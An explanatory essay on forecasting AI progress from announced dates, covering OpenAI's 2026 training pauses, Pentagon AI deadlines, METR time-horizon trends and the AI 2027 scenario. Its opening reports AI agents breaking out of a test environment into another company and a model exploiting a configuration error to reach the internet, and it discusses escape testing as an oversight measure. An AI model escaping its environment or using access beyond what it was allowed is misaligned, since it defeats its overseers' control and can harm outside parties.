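In July, OpenAI's agents were found to have broken out of a test environment and into another company, Hugging Face. On 20 July, OpenAI shut down the service it used for training, which it later brought back with more restrictions. It also paused for two weeks the use of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, on the models it meant to release.

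In September another model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training again and had teams of agents look for ways out of its research environments. The agents found some, and the company fixed the faults. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on 1 October.

OpenAI did not announce that work had restarted until 23 October. Anyone following its public statements until then would have thought the pause had lasted 33 days, three times its real length. To measure such a pause, an outsider needs to know when work stopped and restarted, not when the developer announced it.

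According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI恢复最强AI模型训练 切断互联网访问以防意外* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report, OpenAI will still keep its most advanced models off the internet during training until it believes its safeguards are sufficient. The precaution is sensible, but the condition for ending it is too vague to check, and OpenAI decides when it is met. The second escape came only two months after the July shutdown, so the company was wrong to judge earlier that its safeguards were good enough.

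A more precise condition might be that agents try to escape 1,000 times and never succeed. Even then, assuming the attempts are independent, the true success rate could be as high as 0.3% (with 95% confidence), or about 30 escapes in 10,000 attempts. Testers would also have to use agents at least as capable as the ones in training.

Pausing a model is also less wasteful than stopping work on a ship, because the developer can use the computers for something else. In August OpenAI restricted work on Astra after early signs that it might have critical cyber capabilities. Over the next week, in the training work OpenAI analysed, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the amount for other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the total, which fell by only about 2%.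 A pause on one model may therefore delay that model without slowing the company's research much.

### The Pentagon's AI deadlines

Military dates for AI come with written orders. The Department of War (2026), as the administration now calls the Department of Defense, issued its AI strategy in a memorandum of 9 January. In it, Secretary Pete Hegseth named seven "pace-setting projects", including AI agents for managing battles and a competition to develop drone swarms. Each project had to show progress every month, and its intended users had to give a first demonstration within six months, by 9 July 2026.

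By then at least two of the projects had something to show:

- *Swarm Forge*, the drone competition, had scheduled a demonstration in Florida for 22 to 26 June, with 25 companies chosen from 133 submissions. Jamison (2026), in *DOW CDAO Selects 25 Companies for Crucible 2 Swarm Forge Initiative*, wrote this before the event and expected some of the companies only to observe.
- *Agent Network*, the battle-management project, had a public launch on 25 June. According to Edwards (2026), in *Pentagon Launches ‘Agent Network’ to Advance AI-Enabled Battle Management*, testing and operational evaluation were still to come.

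If the Florida event went ahead and military users took part, Swarm Forge probably met its deadline. The Agent Network announcement was of a launch rather than a demonstration, so it doesn't show whether that project met its deadline. Even a successful demonstration would fall well short of initial operational capability (IOC).

The strategy's best-known deadline is weaker than it first appears. GovCIO's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* reports that the newest models must be deployed to troops within 30 days of their public release. In the memorandum, however, Hegseth tells the Pentagon's AI office to arrange a schedule with suppliers that "enables" such deployment. As with Replicator, what counts as success depends on the verb, and the office could satisfy this one by making 30-day deployment possible without deploying any particular model. The memorandum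 also gives no date by which the arrangement must exist.

It is also unclear when the 30 days begin. GPT-6 Astra went to selected organisations before it went to paying customers, and either date could count as its public release date.

Taken at its strongest, a 30-day rule would be extremely fast by military standards, but AI models change fast enough to make even 30 days significant. The release dates below come mostly from a list that OpenAI publishes:

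| Model | Released in 2026 | Days until the next version | Share of those days the Pentagon would have it, if installing takes 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | 75 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 22 September | 7 | 0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 29 September | 49 | 39% |

A department that needed 90 days would always be at least one version behind. It might do better to skip some versions, because each new model needs testing and the difference between two versions may not matter for the job.

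AI developers also retire old models. TechRadar's *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* reports that OpenAI will withdraw GPT-5.6 from ChatGPT on 23 December 2026, with about a month's notice, and that it generally retires models two generations back. That policy covers ChatGPT and its work tools, and a military contract could have different terms. But a programme that spends years building a system around one model needs the supplier's written promise to keep that model available.

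Hegseth made the 30-day standard a primary criterion for buying models. This could repeat the problem of choosing the earliest bid, because a supplier that doubts it can deliver in 30 days has a reason to promise it anyway. The department can protect itself by asking for the supplier's record on earlier models and by writing a penalty for late delivery into the contract.

The Pentagon will largely judge its own progress. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes Hegseth giving the AI office 30 days to define how it will measure the projects' speed. That office also supports the projects and ranks them by speed and impact. Future funding depends mainly on how much the systems are used and how they affect missions, and the AI office sets those measures too. Use is easy to count, but it can rise just because commanders order people to use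 a system.

Hegseth also expects the faster pace to attract talented people from the technology industry, which gives the department another reason to publicise early successes.

Hegseth also lists testing and certification, which might reveal a problem, among the "blockers" to remove where they hold up rapid fielding. A monthly board can waive any requirement that isn't in law. He argues that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". That may be right for an office assistant that drafts memos, where users can spot mistakes and a new version arrives within weeks, but it is much harder to defend for software that helps choose targets. DOT&E's list of late Army programmes suggests that tests mostly cause delay by finding faults, which soldiers would otherwise discover in the field.

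## Forecasting AI capability from programme dates

A developer's date can help forecast both when a capability will exist and when people will be able to use it. An initial operational capability date covers both, because a unit must have the system in the field by then. With AI, the two dates can be months apart. According to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (The Indian Express, 2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, finished training three models between July and October 2026 and still hadn't released them in early November. Anyone judging Anthropic's capabilities by its public models at that point was more than three months out of date.

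A government worried about what AI agents could do inside a developer's own computers needs to know when a model will have the capability. Deployment comes later, after contracts, testing and training, and is the date an army needs if it wants to use the model. That later work resembles an ordinary defence programme, so the record of past defence programmes is a better guide to how long it will take than to how long the research will take.

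### Converting March 2028

OpenAI announced its goal of an automated AI researcher by March 2028 on 28 October 2025, 29 months ahead. In Dwyer's record of American weapons programmes, schedules grew by a median of 15.4% and an average of 31.3%. Applied to OpenAI's goal, these give:

- median: 29 × 1.154 = 33.5 months, or mid-August 2028
- average: 29 × 1.313 = 38.1 months, or the end of December 2028

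If AI goals followed the same pattern as weapons programmes, OpenAI would have a 50% chance of reaching this goal by August 2028. There are several reasons to doubt that AI goals follow that pattern.

A weapons programme normally has a design before it sets its baseline, but nobody has a design for an automated researcher. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East quotes Altman's warning, "We may totally fail at this goal". That suggests a longer delay than usual. But a developer can copy finished software without building a factory, which removes a common source of delay.

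Dwyer's figures also exclude cancelled programmes. If developers abandon one goal in five, the chance of success by August 2028 falls from 50% to 40%.

The percentages come from schedules of several years. On a six-year plan, 15.4% is 11 months, but on a 29-month plan it is four and a half. A failed training run or a safety pause may delay a plan by the same number of months whatever its length. An 11-month delay would move a March 2028 date to February 2029.

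OpenAI judges whether it has met its own goals, so the recorded growth could be zero, as it was for the research intern goal. But a single past case is very weak evidence, since the next goal is as likely to do worse as to do better.

Even a milestone with an outside judge can be disputed. The Forecasting Research Institute announced that several AI models were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the institute compared new models with human results from 2024. Good Judgment works with superforecasters, so it has a stake in the answer, but a human score from 2024 can't show how well people would do now.

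### How past AI forecasts turned out

Weapons programmes mostly finish late. Forecasts of AI have been wrong in both directions.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on existential risks that included questions about AI. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 questions resolved so far and concludes that participants underestimated AI progress. Three of the questions asked how well the best models would do by June 2025 on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. Experts had assigned probabilities of 21.4%, 25% and 43.5% to the results that occurred (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). Superforecasters did worse, assigning an average probability of 9.7% to the AI outcomes that occurred, against 24.6% for the experts (Longterm Wiki).

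The three test results are closer to one surprise than three, because the same models tend to do well on all such tests. If the results were independent, the experts' probabilities would imply only a 2.3% chance of all three occurring.

A similar bias appeared in an earlier set of forecasts, which the funder Open Philanthropy commissioned from the forecasting site Metaculus in 2019. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, reviewed the 69 of 111 questions that had clear answers by June 2023. Forecasters had underestimated scores on AI tests but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. Someone could therefore have predicted these inputs correctly and still been wrong about test scores.

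Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that forecasts for 2025 were too high on many of the same kinds of test. Forecasters expected the best model to reach 88% by the end of the year on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, and it reached 81%. They underestimated AI companies' revenue by about half. One forecaster who registered predictions in December 2024 reports in Planned Obsolescence that these were also somewhat too high for test scores and much too low for revenue.

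Forecasters were too cautious again in 2026. A researcher at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had expected AI agents to still fail about half of 24-hour software tasks at the end of the year. By February, Claude Opus 4.6 could solve 14 of 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, and the researcher dropped the forecast in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*.

A forecast of how well models would perform without written reasoning failed even faster. Using data up to April 2026, researchers predicted that models would manage tasks of more than seven minutes without it by 2028, and of 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that a model released in September 2026 could probably manage tasks of 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because the model could do nearly all the test tasks.

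These errors do not yield a single correction for AI dates. They do justify a range that includes dates before the announced one as well as after it, though the defence record alone would give little reason to include the earlier dates.

### Dating a capability from METR's trend

METR measures AI capability in a form that can be converted into dates. It times people on a set of tasks, has AI models attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve relating each model's success rate to the time a person needed. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task, measured in human working time, at which its success rate is 50%. A one-week horizon therefore refers to tasks that would take a person a week, though the model may finish them much sooner.

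*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra have a time horizon of about one work week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. Over the whole period from 2019 to 2025, it doubled about every seven months.

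Suppose an automated researcher has to complete projects that take a person three months, or 13 work weeks. Going from one-week projects to 13-week projects takes 3.7 doublings in length, because 2^3.7 is about 13.

| Doubling time | Months needed from September 2026 | Horizon reaches three months |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 13 | October 2027 |
| 7 months | 26 | November 2028 |

The horizon itself is hard to measure. As of January, METR (2026) had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks longer than eight hours and had estimated the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons allowing for uncertainty in the human times. A systematic error in those times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, but no variation changed the doubling time by more than 10%.

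These errors have a fairly small effect on the forecast dates. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, or about four months at the current pace. A 10% error in the doubling time moves the October 2027 date by little more than a month. The forecast depends much more on whether the pace continues and whether METR's tasks resemble the work in question.

According to OpenAI, in October 2026 its agents completed without help 46% of real research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They therefore probably complete half of the tasks that would take a person a little under three hours, which is less than a thirteenth of METR's work week. At METR's pace, closing that gap would take over a year.

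Part of the gap comes from whose hours are counted. Naam explains in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR's times are for a generally skilled programmer, and that an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster. OpenAI's goal concerns the work of its own experts, so the shorter figure is more relevant.

The gap is larger when the work has to be reliable. Naam estimates that OpenAI's agents succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes, while forecasts based on general capability scores imply tasks 33 times longer. The difference is five doublings, or 18 months at METR's pace. He also finds that the length of task the agents can complete at this success rate grew much more slowly between June and October than those forecasts predicted, so the gap may be growing.

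OpenAI's success rates on longer tasks are more encouraging. Its agents completed 35% of the four-to-eight-hour tasks in October, compared with 23% of the two-to-four-hour tasks in March. The length of task they could handle at that level of reliability more than doubled in seven months. Both findings can be true if agents are improving at long tasks but still failing too many short ones. Researchers may also have changed which tasks they give the agents, which would affect either result.

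Delaying the October 2027 date by 13 to 18 months moves it to between November 2028 and April 2029. Even this later date covers only well-defined tasks, while a researcher also has to choose what to study. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). OpenAI's staff still credit people with most of the main ideas behind its latest models, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). There is no comparable trend for judgement, so forecasters who extrapolate have to leave it out or guess.

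### How AI 2027's authors turn a pace into a date

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes month by month how AI might automate its own development by the end of 2027. The project compares its predictions with events, estimates how fast events are moving relative to the scenario, and pushes back the remaining dates in proportion.

One of its milestones is the automated coder, an AI good enough that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The scenario has this at the start of 2027, 1.75 years after publication. The revised date is

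2025.25 + 1.75 ÷ pace

| Pace | Equivalent schedule growth | Automated coder |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 67% | Early 2028 |
| 65% | 54% | December 2027 |
| 75% | 33% | End of July 2027 |
| 90% | 11% | March 2027 |

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) put progress in 2025 at about 65% of the pace forecast in the AI 2027 scenario. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised its estimate to between 70% and 90%. At 75% of the forecast pace, development takes 33% longer than forecast, which is close to Dwyer's average schedule growth for weapons programmes. The similarity is probably a coincidence, since the scenario was a forecast and nobody had promised to carry it out.

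The 65% figure combines very different results. The scenario expected the top score on SWE-bench Verified to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best model reached 74.5%. OpenAI's annual revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. METR's time horizons kept pace with the authors' central calculation but were well behind an erroneous graph they had published.

The forecast also depends on how the authors average the predictions. They averaged by category because nearly half of the 15 predictions were about computing power. The median of the individual predictions was 84%, which would put the automated coder at the end of April 2027, about seven months earlier than the 65% figure does. The authors are also grading their own scenario, though they have published each prediction and its result.

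The method assumes that events will follow the scenario's course at a constant fraction of its speed. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff moved the scenario's final stage, from full coding automation to superintelligence, from late 2027–mid-2029 to mid-2028–mid-2030.

In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues concluded that one important measure, how much AI speeds up AI progress, was ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) had estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's plausible range as 1.3 to 3 times, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. On Anthropic's capability index the speed-up was 1.9 times. Eighty per cent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI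 alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculate that this speed-up is five months ahead of the scenario.

Even in their most aggressive model from August, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4%. The forecast may have been wrong, but the measurement is also uncertain. At the low end of METR's range, AI's contribution would be only about 1.2 times, which wouldn't have been surprising. METR also warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow.

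Progress has sped up much less at OpenAI than at Anthropic. OpenAI's internal version of a similar index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, about 1.2 times the 14 points a year that the research group Epoch AI estimates for the leading models since late 2024. Anthropic's speed-up is therefore a weak reason to bring forward a date for OpenAI.

### When the forecast itself keeps moving

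The slip rate can also be calculated for forecasts. In the podcast episode AXRP's *50* (2026), Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, explains that lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median was close to the scenario's dates when he started writing it. By early 2026, Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder was late 2029. Three months later, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gave his median as mid-2028. The date had moved about 16 months earlier in three months, a slip rate of about −5.

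The forecasts moved sharply again in the autumn. In August, Kokotajlo gave even odds that a superhuman AI researcher, one that would make a company's human researchers unnecessary, would arrive before 2029. In November, he and his co-authors all expected it in 2027. Lifland's forecast moved further. In August he still thought his old median of 2030 for a superhuman coder looked better than their model's date of December 2028, but by November he expected the superhuman researcher, a more demanding milestone, in 2027.

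A programme's slip rate may continue because it reflects unfinished work, but there is no reason to extend a forecaster's slip rate, which reflects changes of mind. If forecasters could tell which way their next revision would go, they should already have made it. Applying the formula for late programmes to a forecast with 12 months left and a slip rate of −4 would give 12 ÷ (1 + 4), or 2.4 months, which is implausible.

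Past revisions are more useful for deciding how wide a forecast's range should be. Kokotajlo's medians have moved by a year or more in both directions since 2025, so a forecast that allows only six months on either side of its median is too narrow.

The November forecasts also depend heavily on evidence about one company. Lifland and colleagues extrapolated several trends and got dates for the superhuman researcher from early 2027 to mid-2028. But many of the inputs were Anthropic's staff surveys, its automation figures or METR's report on it, so the agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it looks. Lifland and colleagues also assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. After OpenAI's pauses in 2026, anyone forecasting an actual date has to account for the chance of another pause.

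### Whether developers' dates are informative

Developers have information that outsiders lack. Six weeks before METR published its figure, Anthropic estimated in a technical report that its progress had sped up by at least 1.5 times. Ryan Greenblatt, an outside researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Zvi argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that people with access to the companies' secrets had been warning about this for some time, and that outsiders should already have believed them.

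The argument depends on METR's estimate being right, and Anthropic controlled much of the evidence. METR had access to unreleased models, training records and staff for 11 weeks, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers. The company was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and fast progress would appeal to investors. Anthropic staff said the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated this as very weak evidence.

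The speed-up may have other explanations. Naam thinks Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals, and cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs explain much of the speed-up. METR is confident that training runs didn't start growing faster. The economists and METR could both be right if the extra money was spent on experiments and staff.

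Inside knowledge is most useful for dates that are close. A developer that has already trained a model can predict fairly well what customers will have in six months, but having that model helps it much less in predicting what they will have in 2028. Developers have an incentive to announce impressive dates no matter how far off those dates are. An announcement for next spring therefore deserves more trust than one for two years ahead, even from the same company.

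The best test would compare developers' predictions with what happened, but there seems to be no systematic study of this. The nearest is Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, which examines one prediction before its deadline. It gives Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all, but puts the chance of "powerful AI" by early 2027 at about 6%. That estimate uses Redwood's own definition of the term, because Anthropic's was too loose to test.

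Another partial test is *Situational Awareness*, an essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner that predicted human-level AI by 2027. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rated three of the essay's eight main predictions as on track, one as wrong and four as undecided. This is a decent interim result for someone with inside experience, but one essay can't show whether companies' official dates are reliable.

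### Turning an announced date into a range

1. Write down a test for the capability, and who will judge it. Decide whether the forecast is for the developer's claim, the capability or its use by others.
2. Count the months from the announcement to the date, and add the growth that similar projects had. For March 2028, the defence median gives August 2028, or February 2029 if delays are about the same length whatever the plan.
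3. Make a separate estimate from a measured trend. METR's trend gives October 2027 for three-month tasks, and roughly November 2028 to April 2029 after a correction for real work.
4. Take a date between the estimates as the median, and explain any weighting. The second half of 2028 is reasonable here. The AI Futures authors' forecasts pull it earlier, and the lack of evidence about judgement pulls it later.
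5. Extend the range by at least a year on each side, unless the nearer limit has already passed. Keep some probability for a date that never comes.
6. For use by others, add time for safety restrictions, release and, in an army, the whole process of buying and testing.
7. Revise the range when the developer publishes new results or changes the definition, and keep the old version.

For OpenAI's goal, using the test suggested earlier of ten three-month projects judged by outside researchers, a forecaster following these steps might give:

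| Event | By the end of March 2028 | By the end of 2028 | By the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI says it has met its goal | 60% | 75% | 85% |
| A system passes the outside test | 30% | 50% | 75% |
| Customers can use such a system | 20% | 40% | 70% |

The percentages are judgements, and someone who trusts METR's trend more than Naam's figures could reasonably raise the middle row by 15 points. A claim by OpenAI is the most likely event because the company can choose the definition. Customer access is the least likely because, even if a system passes the test, OpenAI might use it only for its own research or withhold it as unsafe.
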